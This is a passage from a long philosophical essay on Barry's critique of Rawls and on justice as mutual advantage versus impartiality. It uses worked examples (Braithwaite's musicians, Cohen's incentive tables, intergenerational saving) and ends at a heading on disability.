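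We can measure the effect by changing only Matthew's rating of the din, *d*, while holding fixed how much each man enjoys playing and listening. Nash's rule then gives Luke a share of *(2 − 9d)/14* of the evenings. If Matthew rated the din at −5/9, the two men would divide the evenings equally, and if he rated it at −1, Luke would play on 11 evenings in 14. The division therefore depends on how much Matthew would dislike a noise that he will never hear under any of these agreements.

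Rawls pushed the example further in a footnote to §23 of *A Theory of Justice*. In his version, Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew does not care whether Luke is playing. Matthew can have his best possible evening without any agreement, so he would lose by giving up any evening. Unless Luke can offer him something else, no agreement benefits both, and on this analysis Matthew may drum as often as he likes. Rawls thought that something had clearly gone wrong, and that the analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

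The drummer's advantage comes from his indifference to the violin, which gives him no better claim to the evenings. In the original case, someone could defend the 26 evenings by saying that Matthew wants to play more than Luke does. That defense may not work for the drummer, who need not be any keener on playing than the trumpeter was.

### How an impartial arbitrator would divide the evenings

An impartial arbitrator would ignore what each man could threaten to do. Barry also objected that Braithwaite and his rivals tried to share out satisfaction when they should have shared out opportunities. He called his own answer "a resourcist solution". In its simplest form, it gives each man the right to play undisturbed on half the evenings and lets them trade from there. Luke would average 0.75 on his scale and Matthew 0.61 on his, but the arbitrator would not need to know either figure.

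An arbitrator could be impartial in other ways. Suppose the two scales are comparable after all. An arbitrator who wanted the largest total satisfaction would let Matthew play every evening, because Luke enjoys the trumpet more than Matthew enjoys the piano. The total would be 1.5, compared with 1.22 if Luke always played. An arbitrator who wanted the less satisfied man to do as well as possible would give Luke 9/23 of the evenings, or about 17 out of 43, almost exactly Braithwaite's division. So a division that looks like the result of a hard bargain can also have an impartial justification. None of these arbitrators would change the division if Matthew came to hate the din.

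Barry rejected threat advantage because it turns a difference in power into a difference in what people are due. Matthew's steady nerves no more justify giving him extra evenings than wealth or physical strength would. Nielsen applies the point to people facing starvation, who may do better by accepting subsistence wages, or even by selling themselves into slavery, while the other side gains too. A defender of mutual advantage might answer that such bargains never benefit the strong, because the weak will not keep to them. Nielsen calls this a chancy empirical claim. Even if it were true, it would make the wrongness of slavery depend on how well the slaves could resist, and people with no power to resist might get nothing.

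Pelligra gives the more ordinary example of a poor town that accepts a polluting factory because its only alternative is decline, while the company could build in dozens of other places. Both sides gain, but the town's weak position determines how much pollution it has to accept. This does not prove that the deal is unjust, and a town with better prospects might also accept some pollution in return for jobs. An impartial judge would ask whether the town would have reason to accept these particular terms if it had other options.

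Nielsen concluded that mutual advantage gives people prudent reasons for behaving justly but is not a theory of justice. By 1995 Barry was willing to call it a kind of justice because it restrains people, but Cross regards this as only a concession about terminology.

A self-interested bargainer can fairly reply that nobody has given Matthew a reason to accept less than he could hold out for. Barry agreed that if self-interest is the motive, the terms have to reflect bargaining power, because otherwise the stronger side will try to overturn them. A mutual-advantage theorist therefore cannot remove threat advantage without changing the rest of the theory. By the same reasoning, bargaining power may shift within a few years of an agreement, and whoever has grown stronger will then have a reason to reopen the terms.

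### Whether self-interest would keep the agreement

Barry's other main argument was that self-interested people would break even the agreements that benefit them. The musicians illustrate this poorly, because neither gains by interrupting the other once he is playing. On one of Luke's evenings, Matthew gets 2/9 by listening and only 1/9 by joining in. On one of Matthew's evenings, Luke gets 1/2 by listening and nothing by joining in. Either man could still gain by starting early on the other's evening, since the other would then do better to stay silent.

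Many other agreements are easier to exploit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudia and Laura promise each other a favour. If both keep their promises, each gets a payoff of 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one keeps her promise, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. Once Claudia has done her part, Laura gets more by breaking her word than by keeping it. Hobbes gave this reasoning to a character he called the Foole, who held that breaking a covenant is sometimes the most reasonable thing to do.

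Barry argued that purely self-interested people will reason like the Foole whenever they expect to get away with it. They make the agreement because it benefits them, and they cheat for the same reason. If enough of them cheat, the rules will no longer produce the benefits that made them just. On Barry's third question, self-interest therefore undermines the rules it was supposed to support.

Hobbes had answered the Foole by warning that nobody will make further agreements with a known cheat. The economist Robert Sugden made this answer more exact. Suppose everyone keeps promises to people with a clean record and breaks them to anyone who has cheated an innocent partner. If Laura cheats Claudia, she gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later exchange. Let *δ* be the chance, after each exchange, that there will be another. Laura can expect *δ/(1 − δ)* later exchanges, so she does better by being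 honest if *δ* is more than one half. But this holds only if her later partners find out that she cheated, which according to the encyclopedia becomes less likely as a community grows. Barry's argument was about cheating that people expect to hide.

Gauthier dealt with hidden cheating more directly in an essay responding to *Justice as Impartiality*. He argued that people do best in the long run if others see them as trustworthy, and that by far the best way to seem trustworthy is to be so. He had worked out the idea in *Morals by Agreement*, where he described the constrained maximizer. She does her part in a fair and beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, even when she could gain by cheating, but she does not let known cheats exploit her. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains that a person can aim to do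 as well as possible without picking the most profitable option at every moment, because the way she makes decisions affects the opportunities she gets.

If everyone can tell what everyone else is like, Gauthier is right about the exchange of favours. Two constrained maximizers get 2 each, while any pair that includes a would-be cheat gets 1 each, since nobody trusts the cheat. In real life, it is harder to tell who will cheat. Suppose that constrained maximizers always recognize one another but recognize a cheat only with probability *t*, and that an unrecognized cheat gets 3 and leaves them with 0. If a fraction *r* of the population is constrained, constrained maximizers do better on average than cheats when *t* is greater than *1/(1 + r)*. They need to recognize just over half of the cheats when almost everyone is trustworthy, and more than two-thirds when only half the population is.

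Gauthier's reply may therefore hold in a village but fail in a large city. His critics also doubt that a person can commit herself to a disposition if she would gain by dropping it when the time comes to act on it. Cross thinks it is an open question whether Gauthier or Barry is closer to the truth about how people would behave, and he finds that question a strange basis for deciding what justice is.

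Jonathan Wolff similarly argued that some cheating does not destroy an arrangement, and that whether it spreads far enough to do so depends on contingent facts. He also questioned why a theory of justice should have to address motives, and he considered Barry's three requirements arbitrary. He thought a theory could specify which rules are just and leave it to psychologists, parents and the police to explain how people come to follow them.

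Cross defends Barry by asking what we want the idea of justice to do. Anyone can call a tyrant's orders just, or any arrangement that happens to suit everyone, but we expect justice to move people to act against their own interests at times. To do that, it needs both a standard of conduct and some human motive for meeting it. Barry asked only that people who have the relevant motive find that it supports the rules. He called it "an absurd demand" that a theory be able to make everyone behave well.

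This is a reasonable answer to Wolff, but it weakens the argument from cheating. The impartial motive fits the impartial standard because Barry chose the two to match, and the number of people who have that motive strongly enough to act on it is also contingent. The match also would not persuade someone who lacks the motive. Nielsen, who shared Barry's view of what justice is, thought that getting people to comply was mainly a question of how to bring up children and deserved less importance than philosophers give it. Cross himself says that the mismatch between motive and standard does not settle the case against mutual advantage, because organized self-interest cannot overcome self-interest.

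The objection to threat advantage does not depend on any of this. The drummer's arrangement would be stable, since he gets everything he wants and Luke can do nothing about it, so if it is unjust, the reason cannot be that somebody will cheat.

### A recent defence of mutual advantage

The fullest recent defence of justice as mutual advantage is *Strategic Justice* (2019), by the American philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf. He holds that justice consists of conventions, which he analyses as a kind of equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. People may use a shared signal to coordinate. The musicians could use the calendar, for instance, with Luke playing on even dates and Matthew on odd ones. A convention also requires that another equilibrium was available, as it was here, since the musicians could have swapped dates.

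Vanderschraaf revised Hume's circumstances of justice to fit justice as mutual advantage. On his account, questions of justice arise when people could settle on any of several conventions, each as good as possible for the group, and when anyone who contributes risks being let down by the rest. As Weithman (2021) puts it in *Justice & its motives*, people follow just conventions because each sees that doing so is in her interest.

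This directly answers Barry's third question. If just rules are equilibria, self-interest supports them whenever other people follow them too. An agreement that everyone would secretly break is not an equilibrium, so Vanderschraaf does not have to explain why people would keep it. But he still has to show that societies can sustain good conventions when people have chances to cheat. That requires something like Sugden's repeated exchanges, with enough future dealings and information about who has cheated.

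Stability also does not determine which convention is just. Dividing the evenings equally is an equilibrium for the musicians, but so is letting Matthew play every evening. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used simulated evolution to study which conventions emerge. In his model, pairs of people each claim a third, a half or two-thirds of some good. They get what they claim if the two claims add up to no more than the whole, and nothing otherwise. More successful claims spread through the population. In 62 per cent of 10,000 runs, everyone ended up claiming half. The main alternative was a mix of greedy people and modest people they could exploit.

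The result helps explain why equal division is so common, but everyone in Skyrms's model starts in the same position. No one has a threat advantage like Matthew's, so the model does not show that equal division would emerge between the musicians.

To choose among conventions, Vanderschraaf favours what game theorists call the egalitarian solution, which gives the parties equal gains over their starting point. If the musicians start from the din, this gives Luke 7/23 of the evenings on the original scales. That is over four times what he gets under Nash's rule, but Matthew's tolerance of noise still gives him an advantage. If Matthew rated the din at 0, as Luke does, Luke's share would rise to 9/23. So Vanderschraaf can stay within the mutual-advantage tradition and reduce the effect of threat advantage, but he does not remove that effect.

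*Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) supports Vanderschraaf's criticisms of the usual arguments for Nash's rule but finds possible weaknesses in his case for the egalitarian rule. Any rule of equal gains requires us to compare Luke's gain with Matthew's, which Nash's rule does not. Many philosophers who use game theory think that choosing a common scale for such comparisons requires a moral judgement. If they are right, a theorist cannot justify equal gains by the bargainers' self-interest alone.

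## What did Barry say was wrong with Rawls's parties, and how did his charge change?

Barry (1973) first argued, in *The Liberal Theory of Justice*, that self-interested parties would not choose Rawls's principles, and that people who take no interest in one another are poorly equipped to judge a society. His charge that Rawls had mixed two theories, mutual advantage and impartiality, came sixteen years later, in *Theories of Justice*.

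Barry's 1973 book grew out of an invitation to write a review article, but he decided that a serious judgement of Rawls needed a whole book, according to *Barry, Brian* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*. He thought Rawls's work was important but concluded that the theory he had examined "does not work".

### What self-interested parties would choose

Barry denied that maximin is the rational rule for the parties, and he argued that they would prefer a modified form of average utility to the difference principle. He drew on Rawls's stipulation that the parties know they care much more about reaching a certain threshold than about exceeding it. Rawls took this as support for maximin, but Barry thought it supported a different conclusion, and he later complained that the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had missed the point.

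The three-person example used earlier shows why the threshold matters. Read as incomes, the numbers give everyone 10 under policy A, and 40, 20 and 6 under policy B. If the threshold is 10, and a unit of income below it is worth *k* times as much to a person as a unit above it, someone with an equal chance of being each person prefers policy A whenever *k* is greater than 10. She can protect the poorest person without following maximin, and she will still accept a good trade. If policy B gave 40, 40 and 9.9, she would choose it unless *k* were greater than 600, while a party who followed maximin would refuse it because the poorest person would lose a tenth of a unit.

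Maximin looks even less attractive when no policy can bring everyone up to the threshold. A party who follows it prefers incomes of 9, 9 and 9 to incomes of 30, 12 and 8, although nobody reaches the threshold in the first society and two of the three people do in the second. Rawls could reply that this case does not arise, because he recommended maximin only where the parties can guarantee themselves a satisfactory minimum. In that case, though, they could also adopt a principle that secures the minimum for everyone and then raises the average. It is hard to see what a self-interested party would lose by preferring that principle.

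According to the *Lexicon* entry, Barry misunderstood how Rawls derived maximin, and wrote before Rawls had published his second thoughts. The entry does find Barry's argument for modified average utility plausible. Rawls himself moved partly towards Barry's view. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he said he should have compared his principles separately with a view that keeps the basic liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility. He still favoured the difference principle in that comparison, but admitted that the case for it was less evident than the case for the liberties.

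Barry also questioned the priority that Rawls gave to liberty over economic gains. According to Weale, Barry argued that nobody could derive this priority from the parties' preferences alone. Deriving it would also require knowing how civil and political liberties affect prosperity, since a poor society might have to choose between liberty and prosperity when a rich one does not.

### What mutual disinterest leaves out

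Weale finds the core of the 1973 book in its eleventh chapter, where Barry accused Rawls of confusing what is good for each person with what is good for all of them, a mistake known as the fallacy of composition. In any given society the rich do better than the poor, but a society where everyone is richer may be no better, because affluence brings noise and uses up resources. Barry thought Rawls had moved too quickly from the desire of each party in the original position for a larger share to a judgement about which society is better.

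Mutual disinterest contributes to the problem because it leaves out relations between people, including altruism and envy. Barry thought these may matter to how well a society is doing. He contrasted Rawls's liberalism with a socialist position of his own, which holds that judgements about a society must take account of how its citizens treat one another.

Rawls has a partial answer. A party can take no interest in her neighbours' welfare and still want to live among people who look after one another's children, since she may need the help. But Rawls told the parties to compare shares of primary goods, which hardly include a friendly neighbourhood except where it supports people's self-respect. So Barry's point is a stronger objection to measuring a society by primary goods than to mutual disinterest. Part of the objection to mutual disinterest remains, because the party values her neighbours'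 kindness as a benefit to herself, and nothing in her motives lets her count being kind to them as part of a good life. She knows she may turn out to value being kind, but only as one more private aim.

### From known positions to the veil

By 1989 Barry had a more general diagnosis, based on comparing *A Theory of Justice* with Rawls's 1958 article. In the article, the people who choose principles for judging complaints know who they are and what they own, but not their future circumstances. Each is therefore wary of a principle that happens to suit him now. Rawls compared the resulting restrictions to those a person would keep in mind if his enemy were going to assign him his place.

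Uncertainty about the future does not make people that cautious. Suppose half of a society's members are landowners and half are tenants. The existing rule gives each landowner 12 and each tenant 4, and somebody proposes a rule that would give everyone 7. A landowner whose chance of remaining one is *q* can expect *12q + 4(1 − q)* under the old rule. He will support the new one only if *q* is less than 3/8, and few landowners are that insecure. Rawls also stipulated that nobody would hear any complaints until everyone roughly agreed on the principles. A landowner therefore loses nothing by holding out, because the old rule continues in the meantime.

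Rawls did not want people to profit in this way. In a footnote on Braithwaite's musicians, he rejected giving each person a share "according to his threat advantage". In his account, the people and their situation represented the circumstances in which questions of justice arise, while the procedure of committing oneself in advance represented the constraints of having a morality. He acknowledged a connection with the tradition of Glaucon and Hobbes.

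The veil of ignorance closes the gap in the 1958 procedure. A landowner who does not know that he is one cannot estimate *q* and has no reason to hold out. But Rawls kept the parties self-interested, in the sense of mutual disinterest, and still described society as "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage". The London Review of Books review of Barry's book says Rawls abandoned the circumstances of justice in 1971, but §22 of *A Theory of Justice* restates them.

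### Barry's dilemma

Barry argued that self-interest cannot produce Rawls's principles with or without the veil. If people know their own positions, the better placed will insist on terms that reflect their advantages, as the landowners do. If they do not know, Harsanyi's argument applies and they will maximize average utility. In the example, the veil keeps the landowners from blocking the new, equal rule, but a self-interested chooser still rejects it, because an equal chance of being a landowner or a tenant is worth 8 under the old rule and 7 under the new one.

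Rawls replied that the parties have no basis for assigning probabilities and must not accept terms they could not bear to keep. These replies may help when a bad outcome would be terrible. But a tenant with 4 might live tolerably well and still think it unfair that the landowner has three times as much, and fear of being the tenant does not explain that complaint. According to the London Review of Books, Barry concluded that parties who choose Rawls's two principles must be assuming justice at the start.

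The same review suggests that Rawls was drawn to self-interest because a calculation of advantage promised a definite result, whereas people asked to be fair may disagree about what fairness requires. It also describes Rawls as returning to where he began. In his first article on the subject, published in 1951, he had asked what well-informed and impartial judges would decide. In his Dewey Lectures of 1980, he gave the parties higher-order interests in developing and using their moral powers, one of which is the capacity for a sense of justice. On this interpretation, Rawls had come to accept that he could not derive justice from ordinary wants.

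That may be too simple, because the parties in the later theory still do not act from a sense of justice. They want social conditions in which the citizens they represent can develop one, and a trustee can want that for someone without consulting her own moral views. But the description of what the parties are trying to protect now includes a moral ideal of the person, so Barry could fairly say that their choice is no longer based on self-interest in any sense Hobbes would have recognized.

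### Two theories in Hume

Barry thought Hume too had held two theories of justice. Hume's account of property belongs to the theory of justice as mutual advantage, since he argued that everybody benefits if everybody accepts that secure possession gives a title. In a note to his 1958 article, Rawls quoted Hume's remark that under a stable system of property "every individual person must find himself a gainer". Hume was comparing the system with having no rules of property. A person who owns only her tools gains from the rule because her neighbours can no longer take them, even if others own all the land.

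Hume's impartial side appears in his account of moral approval. He wrote in the *Treatise* that self-interest is the original motive for establishing justice, but he explained our approval of justice by sympathy with the public interest. He also held that we correct our moral judgements by taking a general point of view, so that we do not praise a man merely because he is our friend.

A defender of Hume can say that self-interest and sympathy answer different questions, since self-interest explains how the rules began and sympathy explains why we admire people who keep them. This is a good defence as long as the two support the same rules. They can conflict if the person with only her tools gains a little from a rule that leaves her dependent on the landowners for life. She has a reason to accept the rule because she would be worse off with no rules, but someone who judged her position impartially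 might think a different rule would be fairer. Hume put such weight on the stability of property that he would probably have kept the existing rule, whereas Barry wanted a theory of justice under which her objection to it could succeed.

### From equal opportunity to the difference principle

*Theories of Justice* also contains a reading of Rawls that does not use the original position. According to Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, Barry took it from the second chapter of *A Theory of Justice* and called it Rawls's "fundamental argument for the difference principle". It has two steps, one leading to equality and the other away from it.

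The argument starts with equality of opportunity. A society may open every career to anyone with the right talents, but children from rich families will still be better prepared. Good schools for everyone would reduce that advantage. People with more natural talent would then do better, though they did no more to earn their talent than rich children did to earn their parents. Barry found no cause of inequality that escapes this objection, so he concluded that equality of opportunity, taken seriously, amounts to equality of outcome. In 1973 he had dismissed Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity as adding nothing of value.

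In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* (1995), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) distinguishes this argument from Rawls's own. Cohen thought Barry probably meant that each version of equal opportunity fails by its own standard. Rawls rejected the purely legal version for the simpler reason that it lets morally arbitrary advantages affect people's shares.

The next step allows inequality when everybody gains from it. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. The table gives invented shares of primary goods for two groups. D1, D2 and D3 are Cohen's labels.

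| Arrangement | Talented | Untalented |
|---|---|---|
| D1, initial equality | 10 | 10 |
| D2, inequality with incentives | 20 | 12 |
| D3, equality at a higher level | 16 | 16 |
| E, much greater inequality | 40 | 11 |

If we set D3 aside for now, it would seem irrational to insist on D1, because higher pay in D2 leads the talented to produce more and makes everyone better off. Fisher and McClennen trace the move from D1 to D2 to rational self-interest, since each person prefers a larger share to a smaller one. Mutual advantage is therefore the reason for leaving equality, but the argument needs impartiality to start from equality, because a talented person who cared only about her own share would have no reason to start there.

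Mutual advantage, however, gives the parties a reason to leave D1 but not a reason to choose D2, since everyone also gains by moving from D1 to E, which the talented would much prefer. Barry chose the most equal of the efficient arrangements from which everybody gains, which here is D2, because the worst off then "gain as much as they possibly can from inequality" and would have no reasonable complaint. Fisher and McClennen reach the same arrangement through a form of bargaining that excludes threats. Both ways of choosing D2 rely on more than each side's wish for a larger share.

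The starting point is also open to question. Bertram (2009), in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)*, asks why equality should be less arbitrary than inequality once we have discounted talent and family background. The philosopher Susan Hurley had pressed this objection. Even if nobody deserves a larger share, it does not follow that everybody deserves an equal one. Bertram thinks egalitarians need a positive argument for equality, and Rawls had one available in his view of citizens as free and equal persons.

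### Cohen's objection

Cohen accepted that the initial distribution should be equal, with some reservations about the argument for it. He attacked the departure from equality. In D3, the talented do the same work as in D2, and the two groups split the same total of 32 equally. If D3 is possible, people who reject D2 don't have to settle for D1. The difference principle itself then favours D3, because the worst-off group has 16 instead of 12.

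The obstacle to D3 in Cohen's case is that the talented will not do the extra work for 16, though they are able to. Yet the argument began from the premise that talent gives nobody a claim to a larger share. People who believed that would have trouble explaining why they should have 20 for using their talents while others have 12. According to the review of *Rescuing Justice and Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cohen allowed higher pay for especially arduous or stressful work, as compensation for the burden. He also thought that a society often has good reason to accept D2, but that such reasons outweigh justice rather than make D2 just.

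Other critics had noticed the change of basis earlier. Cohen credits the philosopher David Lyons with observing in 1975 that Rawls's case for leaving equality is not really an argument about justice. In his 1958 article, Rawls said that people might regard incentives as "concessions to human nature" because they may think that people ideally should want to serve one another. He explained their acceptance of incentives by their mutual self-interest. That explanation is harder to use in 1971, when he gave the self-interested motive to imaginary parties and a sense of justice to the citizens who will ask for the higher pay.

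Fisher and McClennen point out that Barry discussed this problem in 1989. He considered treating the difference principle as a second-best rule for people who need incentives, but he knew that Rawls meant it as part of ideal justice. He suggested instead that freedom to choose one's occupation is a basic liberty, which takes priority over the difference principle. A society could secure D3 only through "some combination of coercion and moral suasion", and justice does not demand that talented people yield to either.

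This is a sound objection to drafting doctors, but it does not answer Cohen. A doctor who is free to refuse can still ask whether she ought to, and persuading her does not violate her freedom as conscripting her would. That freedom explains why the state should tolerate D2, but it does not show that just people would bring D2 about.

Fisher and McClennen also reply that if D3 is possible, there must be another arrangement in which the talented have more and the untalented have no less, so equality is again irrational. But such an arrangement would exist only if unequal pay raised production above the level of D3. Cohen allows that a few inequalities might do this for reasons unrelated to anyone's willingness to work. For other inequalities, he would ask again why the talented will not produce more at equal pay.

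Cohen's objection may succeed against Barry's reading of Rawls but not against Rawls's own view. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay argues that the two-step reading is a common mistake. Rawls held that the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and he explicitly rejected the principle that society must compensate people for undeserved inequalities. He judged institutions, and he thought people's shares were fair if they resulted from fair institutions. On this reading, he never intended to cancel the effects of luck, so he did not contradict himself by allowing some of them to remain. This reply has textual support, but Rawls did say that equality is the benchmark for judging improvements, and the reply leaves him needing a reason for choosing it.

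### Whether a mixed theory is incoherent

A procedure can use self-interest for an impartial purpose. When two children share a cake, a parent may let one of them cut it and the other choose the first piece. The child who cuts does so evenly because she wants as much cake as possible, while the parent chose the procedure because she wants them to have equal shares. This is coherent because the motive and the purpose belong to different people. Likewise, Rawls's parties are self-interested, while the impartial purpose belongs to the theorist who designed the original position.

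On this view, the veil has already removed what was objectionable about self-interest, because nobody behind it has any bargaining power they could use to get a larger share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls introduced the veil to make the parties' judgement impartial. The original position seems to meet Barry's own definition of justice as impartiality, whatever the parties' motives are.

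The case of Luke and Matthew shows how far this defence goes. Behind a veil, Matthew could not exploit his tolerance of noise, because he would not know that he was Matthew. But if their scales are comparable and each man thinks he has an equal chance of being either, the best rule for a self-interested chooser is to let Matthew play every evening, which gives an average of 0.75. Luke then never plays. Nobody has threatened him, yet he may reasonably ask why he should have no evenings just because a person who might have been Matthew would have accepted the gamble. The veil removes bias between the two men, but a chooser behind it can still accept a loss to one of them in exchange for a better chance for herself.

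The parent with the cake knows in advance that she wants equal shares, so she can check whether the procedure produced them. Rawls also had a check of a kind, because he adjusted the original position until its results fitted people's considered convictions. He was open about the moral premises in its design, too. "Incoherent" is therefore too strong a word for what Barry found. Barry's better point is that self-interest does little to support the principles. Rawls assumed self-interest because he wanted a definite answer, and the most definite answer it gives is average utility. To avoid that answer, he needed further assumptions about risk and what people can bear. A reader who already thinks the tenant or Luke has a fair complaint may doubt that those assumptions are the real reason to reject average utility.

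The two kinds of reasoning conflict more directly in what a theorist can tell the worst-off person. Suppose one set of institutions gives Ann 12 and Bob 20, and another gives Ann 18 and Bob 11. The difference principle favours the first. A theorist cannot tell Ann that she benefits from it, because she would have had 18 under the alternative. An impartial theorist can tell her that somebody would have been worse off under the alternative than she is now. Cohen caught Barry, himself a critic of mixed theories, giving the wrong answer in several places, including a passage where he says that the person who does badly would do even worse if others did not do better. Barry had warned elsewhere in the book against assuming that the worst-off group always contains the same people. Cohen thought the slip was interesting because a contract among particular people needs fixed identities, while impartial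 reasoning disregards them.

In a note on a third view proposed by Allan Gibbard, Cohen argued that anyone asked to justify a hybrid theory must choose between mutual advantage and impartiality. Ann's case supports him where the two give different reasons for the same principle. It does not rule out using both, since people who have settled on a fair baseline can welcome changes that benefit everyone.

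### Kymlicka's agreement and disagreement with Barry

Nielsen reports that the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, in "Two Theories of Justice" (1990), agreed with Barry that Rawls had mixed two incompatible traditions. Kymlicka was blunter than Barry about which one to drop, calling mutual advantage "an alternative to justice, not an alternative account of justice". He appealed to everyday morality to support this. Nielsen objects that this begs the question against Hobbes's followers, who are willing to give up much of everyday morality if they cannot find a rational basis for it.

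Kymlicka then went further than Barry wanted to. Barry still explained justice through an agreement, though one among people who want to justify their conduct to others. Kymlicka thought justice is fundamentally about giving equal weight to everyone's legitimate interests, not about agreement, and that agreements are valuable when they help us do this. A baby cannot agree to anything, but we owe it consideration because its life can go well or badly. A theorist who accepted this view could still use the veil of ignorance to help people think fairly, but the parties' consent would no longer justify the principles.

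Nielsen shares Kymlicka's doubts about agreement but thinks it may re-enter the argument indirectly. Kymlicka needs some way of knowing that justice requires equal weight for everyone's interests. Nielsen relies on testing moral convictions against one another and against what we know about society, because he does not believe that people can simply see such truths. Kymlicka also has to explain how to compare Luke's and Matthew's claims when they cannot both have what they want, since the principle of equal weight does not settle this. A utilitarian gives equal weight to their satisfaction and lets Matthew play every night.

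Barry kept the idea of agreement but changed the parties to it. His 1973 criticism of Rawls might have led him away from the social contract altogether, as Weale remarks, but by 1989 he had adopted a version of it. His objection to the veil of ignorance also hardened. *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), a Times Higher Education review of *Justice as Impartiality*, describes him as opposing veil-of-ignorance arguments as a way to discover what impartiality requires, alongside his older opposition to mutual advantage. He now wanted the parties to know who they were and to look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

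## Who is left out if justice depends on mutual gain?

The parties in the original position choose principles that will also affect later generations, who inherit whatever their predecessors save or waste and can give nothing back. Critics have raised similar worries about people with severe disabilities, foreigners and animals. In each case the problem may come from the parties' indifference to other people, or from Rawls's rules about who the parties might turn out to be.

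### Saving for later generations

Rawls asked how much each generation should save for the next. He counted knowledge, culture and skills as savings, as well as factories and machines. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, but they know they are all contemporaries.

Suppose there are only two generations. The first has 100 units of primary goods, and the second will have 40 units plus twice whatever the first saves.

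| Amount saved | First generation keeps | Second generation has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 140 |

If a party belongs to the first generation, any saving comes out of her own share. If she belongs to the second, her predecessors have already saved or failed to save, and nothing she agrees to can change that. Suppose a proposed rule requires saving *s*, and her predecessors saved *s₀* if she belongs to the second generation. If she is equally likely to be in either generation, her expected share is *½(100 − s) + ½(40 + 2s₀)*. Raising *s* lowers this, so she votes for no saving, even though she might be one of the people who would have 40.

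Rawls first tried to solve this problem by treating the parties as heads of families who care about their descendants. He had them imagine themselves as fathers and balance what they would set aside for their sons and grandsons against what they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers and grandfathers. He expected poor societies to save little and richer ones more. Saving could stop once just institutions were secure, because he did not think justice requires us to save merely to make later people wealthier.

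The American philosopher Jane English, a former student of Rawls, criticized this repair in *Justice between generations* (1977). *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* describes three of her objections. Rawls wanted to assume as little as possible about the parties' feelings, but concern for one's children is a large assumption. The repair also doesn't cover people who have no children to save for, or children who have no household to save for them. Finally, Rawls did not say how much the heads of families care about their children. English asked whether they would starve to send their children to college, or only drive a Datsun instead of a Buick.

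Her last question is especially awkward for Rawls. If a head of family gives her descendants' share a weight of *b*, she maximizes *(100 − s) + b(40 + 2s)*. She saves nothing if *b* is below one half and everything if it is above. The repair therefore needs a value for *b*, and Rawls had objected to benevolent parties because the same kind of number was missing.

In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry objected that Rawls had made duties to future generations "parasitic on justice among contemporaries". Under the first repair, later people have no claim of their own and do well only if somebody alive now happens to care about them. Such care may not reach very far. If each generation counts for half as much as the one before it, a leak of buried waste ten generations from now counts for less than a thousandth of the same harm today. The people it would hurt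 also cannot retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites Barry on this imbalance of power, which is permanent, unlike the shifting balance among contemporaries.

English's own solution kept the parties' motive unchanged and brought members of different generations into the original position. The best-off members of each generation would first do what they can for the worst-off people of their own time, then save for the worst-off members of the next, so poor people would not have to save for richer successors. She expected slow progress, made easier because it takes much less to oil a machine or write down a discovery than to produce it again. She also accepted that justice might never require a society at subsistence level to begin saving.

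Rawls later dropped the assumption that the parties are heads of families. He instead required them to choose a savings principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* uses both conditions. In the example, *s₀* must now equal *s*, so the party's expectation becomes *70 + s/2*, which rises with the required saving. An equal-chance chooser would make the first generation save everything, while a party who followed maximin would have it save 20. Rawls used neither formula, but under either one the parties now have a reason to save.

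With this repair, the party still wants only the largest share for herself, but Rawls has changed what she may assume about the past. He already required the parties to judge principles by what would happen if everyone complied, so it is a small step to extend this to past generations. But the condition is impartial, and mutual gain does not explain it. As Rawls recognized, the first generation loses by saving and inherits nothing in return. Some critics object that the later account therefore ignores that generation's point of view. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, argues that the objection disappears once we spell out how the parties would reason. A party who might belong to the first generation must consider whether she could live with the rule. In the example she probably could, since she keeps 80, but a first generation that began with 30 would have a much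 stronger complaint.

### Contribution and need

In a 1990 article, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan asked more generally whether people's rights should depend on what they can do for others (reprinted in part in Farrelly, *Contemporary Political Theory*, 2004). He called any view "justice as reciprocity" if it gives a right to share in the gains from cooperation only to people who contribute to those gains, or at least could. On what he called subject-centred views, people have basic rights because of their needs, or because of capacities that have nothing to do with helping or harming anyone.

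Buchanan distinguished two forms of justice as reciprocity. In Gauthier's, people accept moral limits only because they gain from doing so, and someone who can offer nothing has nothing to bargain with. In the other, fairness requires people who benefit from one another's work to give something in return. Under both, a person who can never contribute has no right to support, even in a rich society. Buchanan added that if all moral rights worked this way, as he took Gauthier to believe, contributors could use such a person in experiments on pain without violating anyone's rights.

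Buchanan pointed out that the number of people who can contribute nothing depends on how a society organizes its work. This weakens a reply that defenders of mutual gain might make, that there are very few such people. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to manage contracts and written instructions in a highly literate economy, but could be a full member of a band of hunters or a peasant village. Complex arrangements often produce more for people who can take part in them, so the more able have a reason to prefer them. A theory that gives rights only to contributors cannot settle whether it is just for the more able to choose an arrangement that shuts others out, because who counts as a contributor depends on which arrangement is chosen.

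Buchanan did not count Rawls among the defenders of justice as reciprocity. He read Rawls's later work as holding that people are owed justice because they are free and equal persons, whatever they contribute, and he reported that Rawls confirmed this reading in conversation.

### Disability and the limits of the veil

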